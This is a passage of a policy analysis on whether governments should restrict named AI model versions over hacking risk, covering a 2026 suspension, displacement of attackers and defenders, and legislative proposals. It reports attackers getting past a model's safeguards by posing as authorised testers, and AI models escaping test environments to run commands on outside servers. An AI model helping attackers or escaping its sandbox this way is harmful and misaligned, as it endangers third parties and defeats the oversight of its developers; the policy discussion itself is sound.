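OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, contains a more careful version of the same idea. Since April 2025, it has allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. An open-weight release could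 hardly meet the last condition, because users can remove its safeguards.

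## Does restricting a named version reduce risk or move it elsewhere?

When a government takes one model off the market, people who were using it for attacks can switch to another model or go back to working without AI. The restriction reduces harm only if their attacks then succeed less often. Defenders who relied on the model also lose access to it.

### A simple account of displacement

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts to break into companies each month. They succeed 2% of the time without AI, 10% with the model that officials want to restrict, and 8% with the best substitute that would still be available after a restriction. If they all use the first model before the restriction, it adds eight percentage points to their success rate, or 80 break-ins a month.

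If officials restrict the model and every attacker switches to the substitute, the success rate falls from 10% to 8%, so the restriction removes two of the eight points the model added to the 2% success rate without AI. If half of them switch and the other half give up AI, the average falls to 5% and the restriction removes five points.

Then we have to subtract what defenders lose. Without the model, companies find fewer of their own flaws, and we can suppose that this lets attackers succeed one percentage point more often. Let p₀, pₛ and pᵣ be attackers' success rates without AI, with the substitute and with the restricted model. If s is the share of attackers who switch and d is the defenders' loss in percentage points, then:

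net reduction = (pᵣ − p₀) − s × (pₛ − p₀) − d

The substitute also improves over time. The last column below shows the net reduction once the substitute is as good as the restricted model, if defenders still lose a point.

| Share of attackers who switch | Points removed at first | After subtracting defenders' loss | After the substitute catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Half | 5 | 4 | 3 |
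| None | 8 | 7 | 7 |

If all attackers switch and the substitute improves steadily until it catches up after four months, the restriction helps for two months and does harm afterwards. Lifting it after two months would prevent about ten break-ins, while leaving it in force for all four would prevent none on balance, because the later harm cancels the earlier gain. If only half of the attackers switch, the restriction keeps preventing break-ins even after the substitute has caught up. So how quickly rival developers catch up matters most when attackers switch easily.

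If the loss to defenders were three points instead of one, the restriction would reduce break-ins only when fewer than five in six attackers switched.

The example favors the restriction because it assumes every attacker was using the restricted model. If only a tenth of them were, and all of those switched, the restriction would remove 0.2 points while defenders would still lose a full point. The 10% success rate also has to apply to the product attackers can use. Fable 5 normally passes hacking requests to Opus 4.8, so for an attacker without a jailbreak, it was roughly as useful as Opus 4.8, which stayed on sale.

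### Skilled and unskilled attackers

One argument for restricting a model is that it hinders unskilled attackers most. An experienced hacker can download an open-weight model, remove its refusals and connect it to scanning software. Someone who only knows how to type questions into a website may give up.

The averages in the example could come from two such groups. Suppose unskilled attackers make 800 of the 1,000 attempts and succeed 1% of the time without AI, 5% with the substitute and 6% with the restricted model. Skilled attackers make the other 200 attempts and succeed 6%, 20% and 26% of the time. If all the skilled attackers switch to the substitute, but only a quarter of the unskilled ones do and the rest go without AI, break-ins fall from 100 a month to 56. Break-ins by unskilled attackers fall by two-thirds, from 48 to 16, while those by skilled attackers fall only from 52 to 40.

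That is a large improvement if every break-in does the same damage. But if a skilled attacker does ten times as much damage as an unskilled one, total damage falls by only about 27%. A government that mainly fears foreign intelligence services, as Lutnick's letter implied, should expect less from a restriction than a government that mainly fears unskilled criminals with ransomware.

Open models are also getting easier to use. In The Standard's *A new inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic*, Tiezhen Wang, formerly of Hugging Face, calls Z.ai's GLM-5.2 a "plug-and-play" product that developers can deploy without complicated fine-tuning. Wang was talking about legitimate businesses, but criminals can deploy it just as easily.

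### Where Anthropic's customers went in June

No public record shows what would-be attackers did when Fable 5 went offline. The nearest evidence is about paying customers. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a study on a personal website, used traffic data from OpenRouter to compare how many tokens developers sent to each company's models in June.

| Week | Anthropic | Z.ai | DeepSeek | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
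| June 2–8 | 19.1% | 0% | 28.9% | 3.4% |
| June 9–15 | 20.7% | 0% | 24.5% | 2.9% |
| June 16–22 | 17.7% | 4.7% | 25.3% | 4.3% |
| June 23–29 | 17.6% | 6.7% | 22.1% | 4.5% |

The study concludes that Z.ai took most of the share that Anthropic lost. The figures loosely fit that conclusion, but Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in the same period, and the release appears to have mattered more than the suspension, based on the daily numbers. On Monday, June 15, the first working day after Fable 5 went offline, traffic to Z.ai's existing model was slightly below its usual level. It jumped on Tuesday, when GLM-5.2 first appeared on OpenRouter. The zeros in the table are also misleading, because the older Z.ai model handled nearly 2% of all traffic in early June, according to the study's own daily data.

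Anthropic's loss looks smaller in absolute terms. Its models handled about 4.6 trillion tokens in the week before Fable 5's release, 5.95 trillion in launch week and 5.63 trillion in the last full week of the suspension. Developers were therefore using Anthropic's models more during the suspension than before the release. Some had probably switched to Opus 4.8, as instructed in the error message.

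American companies had also been moving to Chinese models for months. Quartz (2026) reports that they sent more than 30% of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models every week from February 8, compared with 4.5% in the first half of 2025. An OpenRouter analyst told Quartz that open Chinese models were 60% to 90% cheaper than the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Chinese open-weight models held the top five places on OpenRouter by mid-July, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

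OpenRouter's users are unusual because they chose a service that makes switching easy. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, a wider measure based on business spending, found that 43.5% of US businesses paid Anthropic in July, up 1.1 percentage points from June. The two sets of data can both be right, because a company can keep its Anthropic subscription while sending more of its work elsewhere.

The suspension may have had a slower effect on foreign governments. The consultant Paul Triolo says in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) that it was the first time a government had ordered a developer to restrict a particular model by nationality. He expected companies and governments to look at suppliers outside the United States, including Mistral, Cohere and the better Chinese open models. If they switched, a later American order would reach fewer of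 the world's users, so each order could make the next less effective.

### What defenders lost

Security professionals objected to the suspension within days. Turner reports in *Cyber Leaders Warn Anthropic Ban Could Weaken Defenders* that more than 50 of them signed an open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, asking for the controls to end. The signatories warned that the order could weaken defenders while adversaries kept advancing. SC Media reports that the number of signatories later passed 100.

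Many of these people use such models at work, so they were well placed to judge the loss, but they also had a professional interest in getting the tools back. No one has published a count of the flaws that went unrepaired because of the suspension. Cody (2026) notes in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, an essay for a foreign policy website, that Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities before the shutdown. But Mythos 5 had been available for only three days, so Glasswing's partners must have found nearly all of those with its predecessor, Mythos Preview. Anthropic read the order as allowing them to keep using that model, so they lost only the improvement that Mythos 5 made over it.

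Foreign defenders were in a worse position. Gordon reports that institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had received access to Mythos through Glasswing. Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with its cyber defences. On June 26, Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for a list of approved organisations, so most other defenders had to wait longer.

Defenders can also switch to substitutes, and some perform well. *Quantitative Analysis* cites a Semgrep test in which GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, on a score that combines missed flaws and false alarms. But a bank or a power company may have rules against sending its code to a Chinese service, and it may need weeks to approve and install any new model. Criminals don't face these rules or approval delays. The same restriction can therefore hinder defenders more than attackers, even when both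 could in theory use the same substitute.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Economists have studied an earlier case of a government removing one AI product at short notice. On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. Other AI tools stayed available, including GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 GitHub users. They compared four working days before Italy's ban on ChatGPT with four after it, both in Italy and in three countries without a ban (Austria, France and Spain). If programmers' output changed by a different amount in Italy than in the other three countries, the ban was the likely cause.

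The economists found no significant effect on output overall. Less experienced users became about two percentage points more likely to record any productive activity on a given day, from a base of 23%. Project owners also accepted a larger share of these users' proposed changes. Experienced users closed slightly fewer issues, which are reports of bugs or requests for improvements. The economists suggest that less experienced users had been losing time on ChatGPT's faulty code, though they accept that the chatbot may just have been a distraction.

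An earlier version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), gained attention for a much more dramatic result. It used data on about 8,000 users and reported that Italian programmers' output fell by around half for two working days. That figure covered only software releases by users who listed an employer or other organisation, and the other measures of output showed no significant change. The 2024 paper replaces the 2023 version.

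Both versions contain the same evidence that people tried to get around the ban. By comparing Italy with other EU countries, the economists estimated that on the first working day the ban raised Italian interest in virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, by 52.2 percentage points on Google's index of searches. The effect averaged 20.6 points over the week and faded within days, perhaps because people had found what they were looking for. Use of Tor bridges, unlisted entry points to a network that conceals its users' locations, rose by about 9.4%, though ordinary Tor connections hardly changed.

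A search for a VPN does not prove that anyone used one, and the people in this study were not attackers. Still, the Italian case shows a kind of displacement that the simple account leaves out, in which users reach the blocked model by another route instead of switching to a different one. Anthropic prevented this in June by switching its models off everywhere. If it had found a way to block only foreigners, as the letter required, many of them could have tried VPNs. The intelligence services that Lutnick said he was worried about would probably have been among those most willing to lie about their location.

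### What attackers were using in late 2026

Later in the year, officials began to describe which models attackers chose. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency partly attributes the rise to freely available hacking frameworks, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These frameworks let a model run an attack step by step with little supervision. The resellers sell access to hosted models without the developer's permission.

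Attackers reportedly used Artex, the best known framework, to break into the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. Developers originally built such tools so that companies could test their own defences. The NCSC wrote *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, the blog post on which Martin's report is based, to help organisations protect themselves against this type of attack.

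None of the weaknesses these attacks exploited was new. A forgotten password or an unprotected connection might once have gone unnoticed for years, but an AI agent can now find it in minutes. The agency thinks organisations could prevent nearly everything it has seen by following ordinary good practice.

These attackers did not need the best model. A cheap open model may be about as good as Mythos 5 at finding unsecured systems, and an order against one closed model would barely affect someone who wasn't using it. Attackers apparently chose cheap models for the same reason businesses did. The June order didn't cause the shift, since it had ended more than two months before the rise began.

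Resold access is different because it depends on a developer's servers. An order that makes the developer switch a model off also cuts off the resellers' customers. If the order excludes only certain users, they can still reach the model through a reseller whose account looks acceptable. In both cases the reseller can offer another company's model the next day.

The NCSC's evidence is probably biased toward attacks that are easy to detect. It describes the attacks as noisy, and a careful group using a better model would be less likely to appear in its reports. The gap at the top may also be growing again. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two AI models have now solved the hardest hacking range built by the UK's AISI, which contained no planted flaw. The NCSC called this a significant step up in ability. Restricting a model that can do this before any open model can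 would remove much more than the two points in the example.

### When switching makes things worse

Critics of the June order argue that it only moved the risk elsewhere. Cody points out that the government did not restrict GPT-5.5, although OpenAI rates that model's cyber ability as "high". AISI found that GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. Cody concludes that the order did little for national security, gave OpenAI an advantage and took a defensive tool away from Americans.

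This argument is convincing for the behaviour in Amazon's report, which even small models could match, but less so for the full range of what Mythos 5 can do. One success in ten is well below the six or seven that the best closed models managed on the same network in July, so some of the danger would not have moved to GPT-5.5. Cody's wider claim, that governments can't control software, holds only for published weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can work even for open-weight models, at the right chokepoints.

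Monitoring gives the critics a better argument. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 companies and government bodies. According to Cody's summary, the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and the attackers got past its safeguards by posing as a security firm running authorised tests. Anthropic could reconstruct this because the attackers were using its servers. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no developer would have had records to examine.

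Suppose, in the same example, that the restricted model's developer detects and stops 30% of the attackers who would otherwise succeed. Their success rate with that model is then 7%, not 10%. The open substitute has no monitoring, so their success rate with it is still 8%. If every attacker switches, the restriction raises their success rate by one percentage point, even before counting what defenders lose. Well-informed attackers would already have switched, so this applies mainly to careless ones, who are also the ones a developer is most likely to catch.

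The effect of restricting a named version depends on which models attackers switch to. If they move from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, the company hosting the model can still see what they ask. In June, they could have switched to an older model from the same developer, a competitor's hosted model or one of several open models.

### Buying time

The main argument for restricting a new model quickly is that defenders can use the delay to repair their systems. The delay helps only if defenders can use the time better than attackers can.

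Suppose a new model can find 900 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders with early access can repair 300 of them a month. If attackers get the model on the same day as defenders, they can exploit all 900. If defenders get a one-month head start, 600 remain, and after three months none do. Unlike the points in the earlier example, this benefit lasts after the restriction ends, because a repaired flaw stays repaired whichever model an attacker uses next.

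Events in the summer of 2026 give this some support. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that frontier AI could transform hacking within months. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that by late September software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates, and nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected defenders since April, and no open model came close to it at building exploits until August. So defenders had a few months' lead, which software makers seem to have used to fix vulnerabilities.

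But most of that time came from Anthropic's own decision to release the model in stages to users the government approved, and the 18-day suspension added little. Software makers might also have issued many of those fixes without any head start, and a fix does nothing until somebody installs it. When attacks rose in the autumn, they mostly exploited weaknesses that organisations could have dealt with years earlier, so more time would not have helped organisations that weren't using the time they had.

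Defenders have a reason to need more time than attackers. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that they can't yet use AI as freely. An attacker whose AI agent makes a mistake can try again elsewhere, but a hospital that lets an agent change its network risks shutting down its own equipment.

The length of any delay depends on how soon a rival catches up. The Standard reports that Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, has said his company could match Fable before the first quarter of 2027. Z.ai benefits from appearing close to catching up, but independent tests of open models suggest a similar gap. A government would therefore be unwise to plan on a delay of more than about half a year.

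### Leverage over the developer

A restriction can also give officials bargaining power. Italy's regulator let ChatGPT return in late April 2023, about four weeks after blocking it, once OpenAI responded to its privacy concerns. In June 2026 the Commerce Department got Anthropic to retrain its filters, promise early access to future models and report serious jailbreaks. These promises can reduce risk long after the 18-day suspension, even if the suspension itself prevented no attacks. The order may also have made OpenAI more willing to hold back GPT-5.6 when the government asked, though it might have agreed anyway.

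The power to restrict a named version is less useful to a government that uses it unpredictably. Amazon told officials about one jailbreak, and within about a day its business partner, Anthropic, had lost its two best products. The next company that finds a weakness in a model it has invested in may prefer to tell only the developer. Outside researchers who want to keep using a model have a similar reason to stay quiet. The government would then learn about fewer jailbreaks, the opposite of what it asked Anthropic to agree to.

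The safeguards also have to reduce risk across the models attackers can use. Anthropic's new classifier does little to reduce that risk, because Opus 4.8 could already find the same vulnerabilities. The promise of early testing is more useful, because it lets officials test a new ability before it is on general sale.

### Testing the 18-day suspension

On this account, restricting a named version lowers total risk when attackers are using it, or soon will be, and when it is clearly better than their alternatives. Unless it is far better, many of them must also be unable or unwilling to switch. Defenders need to keep their access or get a good replacement. The restriction should end, or officials should extend it to similar models, before substitutes catch up. Risk falls further if the developer accepts safeguards it would otherwise have refused.

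The June suspension does badly on the first two conditions. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few attackers can have come to depend on it. *Quantitative Analysis* cites the research firm Forrester, which thought the direct commercial damage was limited for the same reason. Other models were just as good at the behaviour Amazon reported.

The government's best defence of the suspension is that a much wider jailbreak might otherwise have followed and given the public most of Mythos 5's abilities. Suppose such a jailbreak had a 5% chance of appearing at the start of the 18 days, and would have raised attackers' success rate from 8% to 10%. At 1,000 attempts a month, attackers make 600 in that time, so the jailbreak would have led to 12 extra break-ins. At a 5% chance, the suspension's expected benefit is 0.6 of a break-in prevented. That benefit would be cancelled if the suspension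 also weakened defenders enough to raise attackers' success rate by a tenth of a percentage point.

Officials could reasonably have used larger numbers. The best closed models were several times better than open ones at building complete attacks on a browser, and a few break-ins at power companies could do more damage than hundreds at small businesses. If the jailbreak would have added 20 points instead of two, the restriction would be expected to prevent six break-ins. But officials would need a reason to expect a wider jailbreak, and Anthropic said testers had not found a wider one.

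The suspension ended well before open models caught up, so it avoided the harm of leaving a restriction in place too long. But it was bad for defenders, because approved organisations got Mythos 5 back only after 14 of the 18 days. That left them about four days to use it while the public still couldn't reach Fable 5. At the earlier example's rate of ten repairs a day, they could have fixed 40 flaws in that time, compared with 180 if they had kept access throughout.

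The suspension therefore probably prevented very few attacks, and perhaps none. The government gained Anthropic's promises about future models, but it might have obtained the same promises with a narrower order that restricted Fable 5 and let the defenders who already had Mythos 5 keep it.

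## Which proposals combine the two approaches, and how would they work?

Most recent proposals use one test to decide whom a law covers and another to decide when officials may stop a particular product. The proposals differ on whether the government should examine the model, the company that made it, the decision to publish its weights, or the computers people run it on.

### A legal power to block models

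Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, a proposal for federal law, in the same month that the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and tell the government about serious incidents within 15 days. An outside evaluator would have access to the unredacted report and the most capable models, and would publish its own opinion of the risk.

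The developer would also have to publish a system card, which is a report on a single model, for any model that is materially more capable than its earlier ones. It would have to do the same for a model that is about as capable as an earlier one but has materially weaker safeguards, such as Egret, the invented model with Heron's weights and looser filters.

A government agency could step in if the developer did not publish its reports, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or lacked enough time or access. It could also step in if the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixes the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use.

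Anthropic suggests several ways to limit this power. Legislators could make the agency sue for each remedy. It could still issue temporary orders for imminent dangers, but these would lapse unless a court upheld them. Legislators could also forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of the risk, and require it to hold all covered models of equivalent ability to the same standard.

Lutnick's June letter would have broken all three limits. The Commerce Department relied on the government's own assessment, did not go to court, and took no action against rival models that Anthropic said could do the same things. The proposal suits Anthropic, though the limits would protect its competitors too. The limits' main drawback is that officials who learned of a danger from secret intelligence could not act until an evaluator or the developer confirmed it.

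In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the idea to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which tests aircraft designs and can ground the ones that prove unsafe. In March 2019 the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX 8 and MAX 9 after crashes that killed 346 people. The fault was in those aircraft, so grounding them removed the danger. Withdrawing an AI model would likewise remove the danger from a gap in that model's filters, but it might not remove the danger from skill at hacking, because a competitor's model may have the same skill.

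### Amodei's November plan

On November 30, Amodei (2026) proposed going further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators who work inside the company with the same access as employees. The government could block risky training. A developer with a much stronger new model would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

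Several of these rules apply before release, when a model can already do damage. *Open Models, Closed Minds*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July. During an internal hacking test, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment and ran commands on the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. A rule that applies only once a model is released would not have prevented this.

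VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for an industry getting the government to write rules in its favour. Sacks had already told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fears about AI were "becoming a panic". VandeHei and Allen also report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day. This could mean that the people who know the technology best are worried, or that three leading companies want rules that make it harder for competitors to catch up.

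Whether Sacks is right depends on the details. Under the thresholds in Anthropic's June proposal, a small startup would have no duties. But a company whose spending passed $1 billion would face costs that its bigger rivals could absorb more easily, under standards those rivals had probably helped to write. The waiting period could have the opposite effect. Anthropic's voluntary version applies only to a model that advances the frontier, so it slows the leader and lets its competitors catch up.

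Other critics find the plan too weak. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait and has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He imagines six more generations of Claude after AI starts improving itself without human help. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while six waits of the length Amodei wants in law would total 12 to 18 months.

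Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the two countries would probably need an agreement. Lifland and Häggström mainly fear that people will lose control of superintelligent AI, and neither an order against one model nor a threshold for hacking would do much about that.

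### Regulating large developers

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes regulating companies instead of models. Its sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The developer might have to report regularly on dangerous abilities in any of its models, and separately on any decision likely to greatly increase a model's abilities. The paper leaves open whether the law should only require disclosure or go as far as the constant inspections that nuclear plants face.

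The main argument for placing the duty on the company is that a "new model" is hard to define, as the European Commission also conceded. Officials would not have to decide whether a model is new, because the company would have to report the model's risks whatever it is called.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also show that compute is awkward to count. A law must specify whether to include the compute used when a developer restarts a failed training run or uses one model to write training text for another. A developer might also use a large model to find a more efficient design, then train a small model on that design. The small model could be very capable while staying far below the threshold.

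Capability thresholds give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because finding one brings regulation. Legislators can avoid this by requiring every developer with a budget above a set amount to submit to testing, then basing any further requirements on the results. Anthropic's proposal works roughly like this, although it relies on training compute as well as money.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. American regulators approve drugs one at a time because a pill doesn't change after it leaves the factory, but they supervise banks as whole companies because one bad decision can quickly make a safe product risky. An AI company can likewise become riskier without releasing anything new, for example by loosening a filter or leaving its research open to theft.

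A developer might try to split its spending between several companies to stay under $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already see through such arrangements in banking and labour law, and that so few companies work at the frontier that the trick would be obvious. They admit that they have no very good answer to the worry that dangerous abilities will spread to smaller developers. The release of GLM-5.3 a year after their paper made this gap in their argument more serious.

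### Reviewing open weights

Another proposal, from Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel's *Beyond the Binary*, would make each model's degree of openness depend on a rigorous risk assessment. A developer that wanted to publish a model's weights would first have to show that the model was safe enough. If it couldn't, it could still offer a more restricted form of access. A law based on this proposal would need to name an assessor and set a passing score.

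MacCarthy (2026) calls for the same review of open and closed models in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. His example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that gained internet access during a hacking test because an outside tester made a configuration mistake. It then altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing the weights should exempt version 1.2 from the tests that version 1.1 would face.

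MacCarthy wants Congress to make the review mandatory, both before release and while the model is in use. The government would supervise it, the developer would have to reduce the risks to an acceptable level, and a model that failed would be illegal in the United States. Critics object that safeguards on open models are pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy responds that users can also remove safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation. This is only partly convincing, because the developer of a closed model can watch for both and close the user's account.

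### Controlling uses and access points

The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that generally favours light regulation, would drop export controls on models. It argues that the companies providing access to a model are often best placed to notice and stop abuse. A law based on this argument would require the company hosting a model to investigate when it noticed a suspicious pattern of use.

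The group's main example is Moonshot's open model Kimi K3. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building it by distilling Fable on an industrial scale. He said the company used a platform designed to escape detection and reached export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand. Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened sanctions. The Center points out that the alleged wrongdoing was fraudulent access and smuggled chips, not the publication of weights. Fable 5 had been on public sale for less than three weeks in total before Kimi K3 came out, so if Kratsios is right, Anthropic had very little time to catch the distillation.

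Rules about uses can also grow very broad. HB 1709, a Texas bill from 2025, would have required impact assessments for AI used in decisions about jobs, loans and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a business might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. A duty on hosting companies to look for hacking would be much narrower.

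### How each design handles four cases

To compare these designs, suppose Heron's developer releases a new hosted model, then sells a slightly updated version under another name with looser filters. A small security firm uses fine-tuning and improved tools to make an older model much better at hacking. A Chinese company also publishes the weights of a model as capable as Heron.

| Design | New closed model | Renamed successor | Older model, improved by a small firm | Foreign open-weight model |
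|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June proposal | Outside evaluation; an agency can seek to block it | Covered; looser filters require a new system card | Missed, because the firm is too small | Covered only if the developer is large enough; copies stay online |
| Amodei's November plan | Outside testing, and a wait before it helps build the next model | Same duties; a new wait only if it is much stronger | Probably missed | Out of reach without foreign cooperation |
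| Rules for large developers | The developer reports its risks | Covered whatever its name | Missed, because the firm spends too little | Missed if the developer spends too little or ignores US law |
| Review of open weights only | Not covered | Not covered | Covered only if the firm publishes its weights | A US review would have to come before publication abroad |
| Same review for open and closed models | Must pass before sale | Must pass if officials treat it as new | Covered if officials repeat the review | Must pass to be legal in the US |
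| Control of access points | The host watches for abuse | The host watches for abuse | Works while the model runs on a host's servers | Works on rented computers but not on a user's own |

The security firm's model is the hardest case because a rule with a high spending threshold would not cover the firm, and a rule without one would make officials examine many harmless models to find it. Anthropic proposes that an agency review the criteria at least once a year, and says a capability threshold may make sense later if dangerous models become cheaper to train. Such a threshold would cover the firm's model, provided someone tested it.

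Company-based rules work best when a developer releases a successor model under a new name. MacCarthy's review could run into the problem Ball and Ramakrishnan describe, since officials would need to decide how much a model must change before it has to pass review again.

### What governments can do after publication

After a developer publishes a dangerous model, an attacker still has to download it and find a computer powerful enough to run it. Khawam thinks export controls can still work at steps like these. MacCarthy would require platforms such as Hugging Face to remove banned models, and bar Amazon, Google and Microsoft from running them on their cloud services.

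Controls on cloud services would work best against the largest models. Kimi K3's weights alone take up 18 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Buying the chips would cost several hundred thousand dollars, but renting them costs $36 an hour, at $2 per chip. Most criminals would therefore rent, and a cloud company that checks its customers would have a chance to stop them. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. These checks wouldn't stop people from running OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on their own computers, because it needs only 16 gigabytes of memory.

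MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who argues that an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would download the model anyway. MacCarthy answers that governments ban guns and pirated films even though some people break the law. A ban would probably work against unskilled attackers, but a determined one could get a copy from a foreign site or a friend, and American defenders who obeyed the ban would lose access to the model.

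Amodei accepts that American law can't easily be enforced on servers and customers abroad, and proposes cooperating with China on narrow technical dangers. Requiring foreign models to pass the American review before being sold in the US would give Washington bargaining power. In his November essay, he welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

Governments can also make attacks harder whatever model the attacker uses. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check each order for dangerous sequences. Anthropic proposes stockpiles, disease surveillance and stronger infrastructure, and warns that these take years to build. Ball and Ramakrishnan also favour heavy spending on defences if dangerous abilities spread widely. These defences don't require developers to cooperate, but they do little against a model released next month.

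### Does a licence for weights violate free speech?

If Americans needed a licence to publish weights, the government would decide in advance what they may publish. American courts call this a prior restraint and rarely allow it for speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech.

The closest precedents concern computer code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption exports, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. People don't read a model's billions of weights that way, though researchers do share and study them. A different appeals court ruled in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) that code can be both speech and a working tool. It upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs because the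 order targeted what the program did.

Under the reasoning in *Corley*, a capability threshold would be easier to defend than an order naming one company's weights. With a threshold, the government could show that it was regulating what the weights can do and treating every publisher alike. In speech cases, courts worry about giving officials the discretion to single out one publisher without a written standard.

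Vagle argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. The Supreme Court set out the classic protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. A censor must decide within a short, fixed time, and to stop a film must go to court and prove that the law does not protect it. The later ruling for Daniel Bernstein, since withdrawn, faulted the encryption rules for lacking similar protections.

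A short deadline is risky for AI. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed framework in which CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, must evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a model under that framework, and the developer could go ahead if the deadline passed before CAISI had finished. The requirement would therefore depend on CAISI having enough staff to finish on time. Officials who miss a deadline can still act later on a hosted model, but they cannot recall open weights after release. A licence for weights would need a well-staffed tester, and probably a judge who could extend the deadline for a good reason.

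### The disagreement about cost

A review with a fixed price burdens small developers most. If it cost $2 million, it would take 0.2% of a $1 billion research budget but 10% of a $20 million one. A high spending threshold solves this problem, but it also exempts any small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply. MacCarthy's universal review would cover those companies, along with many open-model startups that pose little danger.

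Some people fear a fast-moving danger and want the government to be able to act the same day. Others worry about arbitrary officials, so they want narrow powers and quick access to a judge. Temporary orders that lapse without a court's approval are a reasonable compromise for hosted models. A company might still lose customers during a mistaken order, but only for a short time.

Regular reporting may be too slow on its own. Anthropic proposes a risk report every six months, but by the end of that period an open model might match the hacking ability of the model under review. Anthropic says developers may need to report more often if progress speeds up.

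Private evaluators could also cause delays or go easy on the developers who hire them. Anthropic suggests rating the evaluators and assigning the best ones at random in important cases. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are only about five frontier developers, so the government could test their models itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a private testing industry that barely exists yet.

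### Bills in Congress

Congress has not passed any of these designs. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, called consensus on federal AI regulation "almost unimaginable this year".

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes closest to mandatory testing. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would have to join an Energy Department testing programme before deploying them, or pay at least $1 million a day. However, the bill sets no score that a model must reach.

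In the House, Representative Lori Trahan's office has published the text of *The Frontier Act* (2026). Its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for others to use, modify or copy, which covers both open-weight downloads and hosted services. Its list of serious safety incidents closely resembles Anthropic's, except that it includes any loss of control of a frontier model, while Anthropic's includes only those that cause death or injury. The escape of OpenAI's models onto Hugging Face's servers would probably qualify under the bill but not under Anthropic's proposal.

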